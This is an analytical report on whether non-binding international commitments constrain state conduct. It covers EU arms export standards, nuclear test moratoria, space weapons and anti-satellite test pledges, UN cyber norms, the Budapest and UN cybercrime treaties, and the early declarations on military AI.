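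Some governments did hold back on particular sales. Officials were more careful about deals that might cause a scandal where campaigners were active and the government published information about its exports. In Britain, the scandal over arms for Iraq became an issue in the 1997 election, and the new Labour government then led the creation of the EU Code. The United States and Wallonia, Belgium's mainly French-speaking region, had fewer such campaigners and were less sensitive to scandal. This restraint is the best evidence in the study that the standards constrained anyone, but it depended on publicity at home and affected individual deals more than overall sales.

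#### The EU's largest exporters

In a separate analysis, Erickson examined nine leading EU exporters from 1990 to 2010. She graded buyers with the Political Terror Scale, which rates how far governments abuse their own people, and controlled for wealth, democracy, internal conflict and oil production. Briefly in the early 2000s, countries with the best human rights records were more likely to receive small arms than those with the worst. By the end of the period the pattern had reversed, though not all of the estimates were statistically significant. Countries with "bad" records consistently received more major weapons than countries with the best records, while the amount received by those with "very bad" records did not differ significantly from the amount received by the best.

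The brief improvement came a few years after the Code, so the Code may have had an effect that wore off. The analysis has no exporters outside the EU for comparison, so it cannot show whether the Code caused the improvement, or whether the nine would have sold even more to abusive governments without it. It also ends two years after the Common Position, too soon to judge whether binding rules worked better.

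*Normative power and organized hypocrisy* examines EU members' arms exports to Libya from 2005 to 2010, a period that spans both the non-binding and the binding rules. It concludes that governments knew the risks, put commercial advantage first and "comprehensively violated" the principles they had agreed on. A legal obligation therefore did not guarantee restraint, but a study of one buyer over six years cannot measure how much difference binding status made.

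Busby, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, points out that it is not obvious what counted as compliance, because the standards kept changing during the period and the Arms Trade Treaty took effect only after Erickson's data end. Only five of Erickson's interviews concerned the United States, the largest exporter. Even so, her sales data and interviews lead to the same conclusion, which makes arms exports the best-documented case of governments endorsing a standard without doing much to meet it.

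### Three decades of nuclear test halts

States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, including 715 by the Soviet Union and more than 1,030 by the United States. According to Truthdig's *The De Facto Nuclear Test Ban Is Under Threat*, activists and independence leaders in Kazakhstan, home of the main Soviet test site, forced Moscow to halt its tests. Under pressure from American activists and members of Congress, the United States responded with a nine-month halt in 1992. President Clinton extended it in July 1993 and announced plans to negotiate a worldwide ban.

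Negotiators completed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Unlike the mine ban, it needs ratification by 44 named states, each of which can hold it up. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), nine of the 44 were still missing in September 2026:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
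- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023.

Outside that group, support is very broad. NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists 178 ratifications.

According to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026), China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all had declared halts to explosive nuclear testing since 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea has tested since. The known conduct of the five states with declared halts has matched the norm against testing for about thirty years without a treaty in force.

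The halts have some legal basis, however, because all five states signed the treaty and so took on a signatory's limited duty not to defeat its purpose. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign, so they never had that duty, and they are the only states known to have tested since 1996. The treaty may have constrained its signatories, but screening would explain the pattern equally well, because states that still wanted to test had good reason not to sign.

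The major powers may also have given up little by halting tests once their testing programmes were complete. The Arms Control Association (2025) notes that American officials have judged explosive tests unnecessary to keep the country's weapons reliable. Experts told Defense News (Losey 2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up. The United States has carried out about half of all tests, so it gains from a rule that stops everyone, while a country with less test data gives up more.

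#### The position in 2026

In October 2025 President Trump suggested that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The next day the United States cast the only vote against a General Assembly committee resolution supporting the test ban treaty, while 172 countries voted in favour, according to InDepthNews. The administration has also said it will not seek ratification, which may weaken any legal duty the US signature created. Russia also threatened to resume testing. In April 2026 Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, warned that one country's test would lead others to follow (Lederer 2026, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*).

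Neither country had openly resumed explosive nuclear tests by September 2026, and the United Nations disarmament chief was still warning against doing so. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February. The Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* calls the halt in testing one meaningful constraint that remains.

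Small nuclear explosions are harder to confirm than large ones, which are easy to detect. The United States alleges that China has tested in secret by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in an underground space large enough to muffle the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links this allegation to an American experiment in Nevada on 30 September 2026. NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, says the experiment used chemical explosives to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests.

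China, Russia and the United States may not agree on what they have promised. The Deep Cuts Commission, the expert group that published Rusten's paper, urges them to discuss how each understands its own halt to nuclear testing. It also wants them to open their test sites enough to confirm compliance with a "zero-yield" standard, which rules out even very small nuclear explosions. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was seeking such visits with China in October 2026.

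A suspected breach might draw little criticism. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, expected the Non-Aligned states, a large group outside both sides' alliances, not to criticise China based on American claims. These states had also been reluctant to criticise Russia for withdrawing its ratification. If a government expects many others to stay silent, concern for its reputation gives it less reason to keep its word.

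### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union both said they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in space. The UN General Assembly welcomed this in October and called on all states to do the same. In December it unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for the exploration and use of space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made many of those principles legally binding, along with a ban on placing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

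The two countries that could have put nuclear weapons in orbit promised at the same time not to, and neither had to remove a weapon. The promise was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, which probably helps explain why a treaty followed so quickly. It may still have prevented a costly competition, but nobody can say how many nuclear weapons either side would otherwise have put in orbit.

The treaty bans nuclear weapons in space but leaves other weapons there largely unregulated. Experts cited in PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026) think it needs updating.

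### Missile tests against satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which travel from Earth to hit a satellite. Such tests scatter debris that can damage other spacecraft for years. China's test in 2007 reportedly created more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and Russia's in November 2021 more than 1,500. The United States and India are the only other countries to have destroyed satellites this way. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) lists 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from weapons tests by the four countries, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

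Other governments soon made the same pledge. Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, counted 37 states, including the United States, in October 2023. By early 2025 the number had risen only to 38, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Of the four countries that have carried out such tests, only the United States has made the pledge, so the other endorsers promised not to do something they had never done.

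In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that encouraged states to make the pledge but did not commit them to it. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. By October 2023, fewer than a quarter of the states that voted yes had made the pledge. Sooi interviewed representatives or experts from eight countries and received written answers from Nigeria. The South African interviewee said that many developing countries lacked the technical and legal experts to advise on a formal commitment. The Philippine interviewee thought that countries with the missiles should make the pledge first. Brazil had urged others to make the pledge without making it itself.

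These answers show that the lack of a pledge is weak evidence of opposition, at least for countries without the missiles. A yes vote is also weak evidence of support for a treaty. Israel, for example, voted for the resolution but dissociated itself from the paragraph that mentioned legally binding agreements.

#### What the American pledge cost

The U.S. pledge not to conduct debris-creating anti-satellite tests made explicit what had been implicit policy since 2008, according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The Department of Defense strongly supported the pledge because debris threatens the satellites that American forces depend on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that the United States did not need more tests. Satellites follow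 predictable paths, so a country can check its missiles through missile defence trials and simulations. It also argues that the United States would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites.

The evidence points to screening, meaning that states pledge restraint they would have shown anyway. The United States had gone 14 years without a destructive anti-satellite test before it promised in 2022 not to conduct one. The absence of such tests since then is weak evidence that the pledge had any effect. China, the United States, India and Russia each destroyed one of their own satellites between 2007 and 2021, or four tests in 15 years. If tests came at random at that rate, a gap of four and a half years would occur about 30 per cent of the time without any pledge. The FAS account lists no destructive test after 2021, so China, India and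 Russia, which refused the pledge, have apparently behaved like the United States.

China and Russia objected that the pledge was too narrow. It does not cover developing or using the missiles, or non-destructive tests. Russian officials called the pledge a political ploy to deny other countries a "shield". It also does not cover weapons based in orbit, such as the interceptors planned for Golden Dome, the missile defence project that the United States announced in 2025. In December 2026 an American admiral disclosed that China had tested a space-based weapon for missile defence, and the US Air Force secretary confirmed that the United States had also tested weapons in space, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026).

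#### Rival proposals for a treaty

No treaty has followed the pledge. At United Nations talks in July 2026, some governments suggested a legally binding ban on debris-creating tests. The next month, the EU told the Conference on Disarmament that it wanted norms of responsible behaviour alongside future binding agreements, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* (2026).

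China and Russia want a different treaty. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador argued that voluntary rules had failed to stop the spread of weapons in space and called for talks on a Chinese-Russian draft, according to Xinhua's *中国裁军大使呼吁防止外空军备竞赛和武器化* (2026). Russia proposed legal obligations not to place any weapons in space, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия предлагает ООН принять обязательства о неразмещении оружия в космосе* (2026). France objects that the joint draft does not address threats from the ground, such as destructive missile tests. Each side thus favours a rule that would restrict the other's projects more than its own. The United States voted in 2025 against the annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space, according to Raju's *Space security governance* (2026).

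A state that refuses to endorse a declaration may still support binding law on the subject. China and Russia reject the pledge but ask for a treaty, while the United States made the pledge but opposes much of what they want to negotiate. An observer who counted only endorsements would miss this disagreement over what a treaty should cover.

### Cost, visibility and rivalry

| Promise | Who bore the cost | Could others see a breach? | Did rivals move together? | Binding law |
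|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU export standards, 1998 | Exporters, with each refused sale | Only where governments published their sales | No, China and Russia were outside | Common Position, 2008; Arms Trade Treaty in force, 2014 |
| Nuclear test halts, 1990s | The nuclear powers, probably least the United States | Yes for large tests, not always for small ones | Yes | Treaty of 1996, not in force |
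| No nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 | The United States and the Soviet Union, but only future options | They could see launches, but not easily what was on board | Yes | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 |
| No destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | The United States, slightly; most other endorsers, nothing | Yes, nobody disputes who carried out past tests | No | None |

Arms exporters, who gave something up each time they refused a sale, changed their conduct least. The other promises required less, and states have apparently kept them. The argument about depth predicts this pattern, so the better records are not good evidence that the promises constrained anyone. Screening explains the record on the anti-satellite pledge well, and a similar account fits the promise about nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither screening nor constraint explains much of the record on arms exports, where states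 seem to have endorsed promises out of concern for their reputation but changed their sales little.

The nuclear test halts are a more plausible case of constraint. Governments first accepted them under political pressure, and each major power has had reason to expect that if it tested, the others would too. Even so, a government may hold back more because it fears the others' tests than because of its own promise.

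When the main rivals promised restraint together, in 1963 and the early 1990s, they agreed on a treaty within about four years. They have made no such joint promise on anti-satellite missiles. A treaty can take effect without some of the largest powers if its rules do not require their ratification, as the Arms Trade Treaty and the landmine ban did.

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The anti-satellite pledge, for instance, was both the easiest to check and among the least demanding to keep, so either could explain its record. All four promises are also well known, and a search that included forgotten ones might find more failures. The test halts may soon provide better evidence. If one nuclear power tests openly and the others hold back even though they would gain from testing, there will be stronger evidence that promises constrain the states that held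 back.

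## Norms that every state endorsed: conduct in cyberspace

China and Russia refused the anti-satellite pledge, but every UN member has endorsed the UN norms for state conduct in cyberspace. Since there are no non-endorsing states for comparison, the useful evidence is whether states changed their conduct after 2015 and which of them later accepted binding law.

### The 11 norms of 2015

Experts from 20 states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on the norms in June 2015. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists 11 of them, all voluntary. States should:

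- cooperate to make information technology more secure and stable;
- consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to attribute;
- not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
- exchange information and help prosecute criminal and terrorist use of the technology;
- respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
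- not damage critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, in breach of international law;
- protect their own critical infrastructure;
- respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure;
- keep supply chains secure and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools;
- encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly;
- not harm other states' emergency response teams for computer incidents, or use their own to attack.

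Most of these norms concern cooperation and defence. Those on critical infrastructure and emergency response teams most directly limit a state's own operations. The United States had promoted several of the norms beforehand, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* credits it with getting the language it preferred on critical infrastructure.

In December 2015 the General Assembly welcomed the experts' report without a vote and called on all members to be guided by it. Accepting a text without a vote is about the least demanding way to endorse it, and most governments had no seat in the expert group. In *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026), a history of the later talks for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Kastelic finds no state on record as opposing the norms. But Cuba and Iran complained that too few countries had helped to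 write them.

### What would count as keeping one of them

To show that a state had broken the norm against damaging critical infrastructure, an observer would need to establish that the state carried out or knowingly supported the operation, that the damage was intentional, that the target was critical infrastructure, and that the operation violated the state's obligations under international law.

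On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly adopted its resolution, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. This was plainly intentional damage to critical infrastructure. Ukraine blamed Russia, which has denied involvement in such attacks. The United States did not charge anyone until October 2020, when it indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and several others. An analyst counting breaches of the norms in 2017 would have had to rely on Ukraine's accusation and the work of private security companies.

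The experts wrote that the norms do not limit any action that international law otherwise permits, so this norm forbids only what the law already forbids. In Downs and colleagues' terms, it has little depth, at least on paper. Governments also disagree about what the law forbids, and many have not stated a view. Only 37 states have published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026).

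Some operations seem to fall just outside the norm's wording. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt those networks in a future conflict. China denied it. If the account is right, the hackers had prepared to do damage but had not yet done any, and the norm covers damage and impairment but not preparation.

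A state can also fall short for innocent reasons. The experts acknowledged that developing countries might not be able to put the norms into practice until they had the capacity. A government that ignores a request to stop an attack from its territory may be complicit, or it may have nobody who can trace the attack.

The Berlin think tank interface believes the UN norms often lack the clarity or enforcement needed to prevent irresponsible conduct. It is also unsure how far states with advanced offensive programmes try to comply with international law.

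### Counting operations before and after 2015

The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, the best-known collection of data on state cyber operations, records who started each operation between pairs of rival states, along with its target, aim and severity. Its founders, the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, reported in 2014 that only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had launched cyber attacks on each other between 2001 and 2011, mostly with limited effects. Later versions of the dataset extend to 2020.

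That early finding shows that states were already holding back from severe attacks on each other years before the experts met. Their restraint after 2015 may therefore only be a continuation of earlier behavior, not a result of the norms.

A simple count before and after 2015 would also be misleading because the share of operations that become public changes. Suppose, using invented figures, that states carried out 100 operations before the norms and investigators identified 20 of them. Afterwards, states carried out only 60, but investigators had improved and identified 30. The dataset would show a 50 per cent rise, although the real number had fallen by 40 per cent. If states instead became better at hiding their operations, the dataset could show a fall when the real number had not fallen.

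Because all states endorsed the norms at once, there is no comparison group like the non-ratifiers in the Sofia Protocol studies. A researcher might compare targets instead. If attacks on power grids and hospitals fell relative to attacks on targets the norms do not mention, that would be some evidence of an effect. But several governments have since required infrastructure operators to report incidents, which makes attacks on them more visible than attacks on other targets. The comparison would need to correct for this difference, and nobody knows how to do that precisely.

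Researchers have also studied how governments respond to cyber operations. In *Revisiting past cyber operations in light of new cyber norms*, Broeders, de Busser and colleagues (2022) reassessed five operations that observers have blamed on states, from the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 to the destructive NotPetya software of 2017, to see whether current thinking about norms and law would have changed how states judged them. Five famous cases can help clarify what the norms cover, but not how often states comply with them.

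*Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* uses the European Repository of Cyber Incidents to trace when governments publicly blamed another state for a cyber operation between 2000 and 2023. It argues that these accusations express disapproval and can gradually shape what states regard as acceptable. Its main case is Iran's 2022 attack on Albanian government systems, after which Albania broke off diplomatic relations, a heavier penalty than most breaches of a declaration bring. But within days another attack disrupted the Albanian police's computer systems, and Albania blamed Iran again.

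None of these studies isolates an effect of the norms on what states do. The norms may have prevented some attacks, but datasets do not record attacks that governments decide against.

Scholars also disagree about whether the norms could become law by themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank, described them as a possible precursor to customary international law, meaning rules that bind states because states consistently follow them and regard them as obligatory. ORF America's *In Cyberspace, Actions—Not Words—Define Norms* also treats practice as the source of norms, but argues that governments are making cyber operations normal by using them repeatedly, since they are cheap and carry little risk. If custom follows practice, what states do after endorsing the norms matters more than the endorsement, and so far their practice has been mixed at best.

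### The American and Chinese promise on trade secrets

In September 2015, China and the United States made each other a narrower promise that was somewhat easier to test. When Xi Jinping visited Barack Obama in Washington, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking that stole trade secrets to give their companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover spying on governments or stealing weapon designs for an army's own use.

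FireEye, an American security company, published the main measurement in June 2016, covering 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. Intrusions had dropped sharply, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and extended to 25 countries besides the United States. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015.

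The timing resembles von Stein's finding that countries removed their restrictions before accepting the IMF obligation. If hacking had already been falling for a year in many countries at once, a promise to one of them is unlikely to have started the decline.

Several other things may explain the decline. In May 2014, around the time it began, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing from American companies. In April 2015 Obama created a legal basis for sanctions against foreign hackers, and in the months before Xi's visit, officials and commentators in Washington increasingly debated using sanctions against China (Carnegie Endowment, 2016). Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private clients. FireEye pointed to a mixture of military reform, public exposure and American pressure.

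The hackers may also have become harder to detect. A security company observes only the networks it protects or investigates. If the work moved from army units to more careful intelligence officers and contractors, detected intrusions would fall more than actual ones.

Later American findings make this more plausible. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese hacking for commercial gain had continued. The next month the Justice Department charged two men, whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign that reached dozens of companies through the firms that managed their computer systems. The department said the intrusions through these firms began in about 2014, so if the charges are right, they continued while measured intrusions were falling. American officials said the conduct violated the 2015 promise. China rejected the accusations.

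The fall in detected intrusions was probably real, since FireEye found it across many groups and countries. But the threat of punishment could have produced both the fall and the promise, and that fits the dates better than the idea that the promise caused the fall. The promise may still have prolonged the restraint for a year or two, much as Article VIII may have done at the IMF. A comparison with countries that had no such promise might have settled this, but Britain received a similar one in October 2015, and the G20 group of the largest economies adopted the same principle in November.

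### Declarations that some states declined

Governments have since written several cyber declarations that only some states endorsed. These declarations reveal more about individual states than universally endorsed norms do, though nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of how endorsers and non-endorsers later behaved.

France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. More than 50 governments endorsed its principles at the start, along with hundreds of companies and other organisations. China and Russia did not endorse them, and the United States did not join until November 2021, under a new president. Its three-year absence was a poor guide to its view of binding law, because in 2006 it had ratified a cybercrime treaty that the Paris Call describes as a key tool. China and Russia, by contrast, have also rejected that treaty.

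The Counter Ransomware Initiative, an American-led group of governments, made a more specific promise about ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In November 2023 its members declared that institutions under their national governments' authority should not pay these ransoms. The declaration did not cover private companies, which make many of the payments.

Britain and Australia later provided the clearest examples here of endorsers moving towards binding rules of their own. In July 2025 the British government announced that it would ban all public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Since May 2025, Australian law has required larger businesses to report any payment. Britain, however, had led the drafting of the 2023 statement with Singapore, so its plan could equally have come from an existing wish to stop payments or from the promise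 itself.

The Pall Mall Process deals with commercial spyware and other hacking tools that companies sell to governments. Britain and France started it in February 2024 with a declaration, and a code of practice for states followed in April 2025. Both are non-binding. Israel, where several leading spyware companies began, did not endorse the declaration. As with anti-satellite missiles, some of the most important restraint would have to come from a state that did not join the pledge.

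The United States endorsed the Pall Mall texts on commercial spyware. In August 2025, its immigration enforcement agency revived a suspended contract with the spyware company Paragon. This did not clearly break any promise, because the texts call for lawful and responsible use rather than an end to purchases. Identifying a breach would have required evidence of how the agency used the product, which such agencies seldom publish.

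The process has modestly influenced the wording of proposals at the United Nations. Kastelic reports that some states drew on it when they suggested further guidance for the norm on malicious tools, to encourage national measures against the spread of such tools. At a UN meeting in July 2026, several delegations still described the proliferation of spyware and intrusion tools as a threat.

### Two treaties on cybercrime

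Two cybercrime treaties could show whether supporters of the norms accept binding law, but neither is a substitute for a binding version of the norms. The treaties require governments to outlaw acts such as hacking and fraud and to help each other investigate them. They do not regulate a government's own operations.

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | November 2001 | October 2025 |
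| Origin | Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation | Proposed by Russia, negotiated at the United Nations |
| How outside states join | By invitation, with the existing parties' agreement | Open to every state |
| Signatures | Nearly all signatories have ratified | 96 |
| Parties | 84 | 3 |
| In force | Since 2004 | No, it needs 40 ratifications |

The Budapest figure starts from the 82 parties listed as of 2 June in the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* adds Seychelles (September) and Kazakhstan (October), whose memberships take effect in early 2027. The figures for the UN treaty come from Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (4 December 2026).

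A state from outside the Council of Europe that wants to join the Budapest Convention must first show that it has the necessary laws, or a draft of them, as the Council of Europe's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols* explains. The parties then decide whether to invite it. Membership is thus good evidence that a government has done some of the legislative work.

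The convention's influence also reaches states that never joined. By December 2025, about 134 states had criminal laws that largely matched the convention's list of offences, and 104 had similar investigative powers, according to a Council of Europe survey. Some non-members probably copied the convention's text, while others may have arrived at similar laws on their own.

#### Who signed the newer treaty

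In 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian-sponsored resolution to start negotiating the UN convention. Australia voted against it. According to EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, Australia had been a vocal defender of the Budapest Convention, and European Union members had consistently opposed Russian attempts to replace it.

The General Assembly adopted the UN convention without a vote in December 2024, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*. By December 2026, Australia and two-thirds of the European Union's members had signed it. Russia had asked for a treaty that also covered "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities", as Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion,’* recounts, but received one about hacking and fraud. Opposition to negotiations was therefore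 a poor predictor of whether a state would sign, because opponents had taken part and helped to shape the text.

The lists of names can be counted in the same way as for landmines. The United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* lists 79 signatories up to July 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* adds 16 more up to 25 September. One of the 95 is the European Union, which leaves 94 states.

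| | Signed the UN convention | Did not sign | Total | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest parties | 44 | 40 | 84 | 52% |
| Other states | 50 | 63 | 113 | 44% |
| All states | 94 | 103 | 197 | 48% |

Budapest parties make up 47 per cent of the states that signed the UN treaty and 39 per cent of those that did not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so belonging to one binding treaty on cybercrime is almost no help in predicting whether a state has signed the other. Budapest parties that have not signed the UN treaty include Israel, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States. Some may object to its content, while others may see no need for it.

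The 20 states whose experts wrote the 2015 norms are a rough proxy for early supporters. Thirteen of them (65 per cent) have signed the UN convention, compared with 81 of the other 177 states (46 per cent). The gap might reflect Elsig and Milewicz's finding that states that take part in drafting are quicker to sign. But the experts wrote a different text on a different subject, and the organisers chose the 20 partly for geographical balance, so the gap is only suggestive. Eleven of the 20 belong to the Budapest Convention.

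Far more states have signed the convention than ratified it. The only parties so far are Azerbaijan, Qatar and Viet Nam, none of which was among the 20, and all three attached reservations. Qatar does not consider itself bound by three articles that it judges incompatible with Islamic law and its own legislation. Russia, which proposed the treaty, has not ratified it either. Its government planned to send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations of its own. The convention opened for signature little more than a year ago, so for most of these states it is too early to treat the lack of ratification as a refusal.

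Disputes about the treaty have continued since its adoption. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that governments failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for the conference of its parties, mainly because they disagreed about the role of non-governmental groups. Governments are due to meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating an additional protocol, which Propp regards as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information.

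### Supporters of the norms who oppose a treaty

No binding treaty on state conduct in cyberspace has followed the 11 norms, and many of their strongest advocates do not want one. A UN working group open to all members discussed the matter in 11 sessions from 2021 to 2025. By Kastelic's count, delegations spoke more than 800 times there about rules, norms and principles, and they disagreed mainly about whether to carry out the existing norms or write something new.

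Canada, Estonia, Germany, Poland and the United States were among the states that strongly opposed negotiating a treaty. They argued that states were not complying with existing norms and that a new text would not fix this. Russia proposed a binding convention on information security, with Belarus, Cuba, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors. Russia argued that voluntary norms benefit only the states with the most advanced capabilities.

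These positions do not match the two camps' records on cybercrime law. All five opponents belong to the Budapest Convention, and all but the United States have signed the UN convention. None of the seven countries behind the Russian proposal belongs to the Budapest Convention, but all except Syria have signed the UN one. A government's willingness to accept binding law thus depends heavily on what the law would restrict and who drafted it. Several of the leading states supported the voluntary norms but opposed a treaty on state conduct, so observers who treated that support as a step towards a treaty would have been wrong.

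Supporting a treaty is no better a sign of good conduct than endorsing the norms. Russia supports a treaty, yet several Western governments accuse it of attacks that the norms already rule out. Russia gave the working group a review of how its national laws match the norms, but such a review covers legislation, not what its intelligence services do abroad.

The working group ended in July 2025 with a report that every state accepted. The report took note of a voluntary checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms. States had proposed new norms, including some on artificial intelligence, but none won consensus. In their closing statements, states still disagreed about whether a treaty should come next.

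States agreed to make their talks on cyberspace permanent. The new body, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Delegations adopted a two-year agenda and heard about plans for two specialised groups, one on emerging threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping countries build the capacity to protect it. Some governments objected to the accreditation of outside organisations, and others complained that these objections kept expertise out of the discussions.

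The Global Mechanism works by consensus, so opponents of a treaty can block one there, just as other states can block new norms. Supporters of a treaty on state conduct could instead go through the General Assembly, which opened negotiations on the cybercrime convention by majority vote even though 60 states objected. They might well get a text, but the states with the most advanced cyber forces would be free not to join.

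## Majority support without the main military powers: autonomous weapons and military AI

Talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, like those on cyberspace, and several of the states that oppose a treaty have the most advanced technology. But governments have written non-binding texts on military AI that only some states endorsed, so researchers can compare the endorsers with the rest.

A group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that supporters of a landmine ban bypassed in 1996. The group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. By that definition, a drone that searches an area and strikes whatever its software classifies as a tank is autonomous, but a drone that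 an operator steers onto a tank is not.

Military AI is a much wider subject than autonomous weapons. It includes software that suggests targets to an officer and programs that schedule repairs or run the payroll.

Since 2023, dozens of governments have endorsed non-binding declarations on the responsible use of military AI. A larger number want binding rules on autonomous weapons, and many of them want those rules to be a new protocol to the convention.

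### The American declaration

The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces the revised text. Endorsing states say they will implement ten measures, which include having senior officials oversee systems whose failure would have serious consequences, testing military systems throughout their working lives, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

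Several of these measures were already American policy. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, trace the measure on bias to one of the Defense Department's ethical principles and note that NATO has a very similar one. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. A department directive also already required senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The declaration therefore called for little change in American policy, though it may have called for more from governments with no such policies.

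The revision also removed the most sensitive promise, which concerned decisions about nuclear weapons. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, reports that this was one of 12 principles in the February version. Most endorsers joined only once the November version had dropped it.

The number of endorsers grew quickly at first. On 1 November 2023 the American vice president announced that 31 other countries had endorsed the declaration. Less than two weeks later, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) listed 45, or 46 with the United States. By the first meeting of endorsers in March 2024 there were 54, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Later that year,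 a senior Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop put the total at almost 60. Ukraine, Israel and Ethiopia were among the later endorsers.

China, India, Iran, North Korea and Russia had not endorsed the declaration when Breaking Defense examined the list of endorsers in March 2024. As with the anti-satellite pledge, most of the states that joined the United States in promising restraint were not its rivals.

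### Three summits and a shrinking list

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, grew out of a demand for binding law. The Dutch parliament had passed a motion in 2021 calling on the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The summit instead produced a non-binding "call to action".

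| Text | Date | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Between 50 and just over 60, depending on the source | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | February 2023, revised in November | 46 in November 2023, almost 60 in late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

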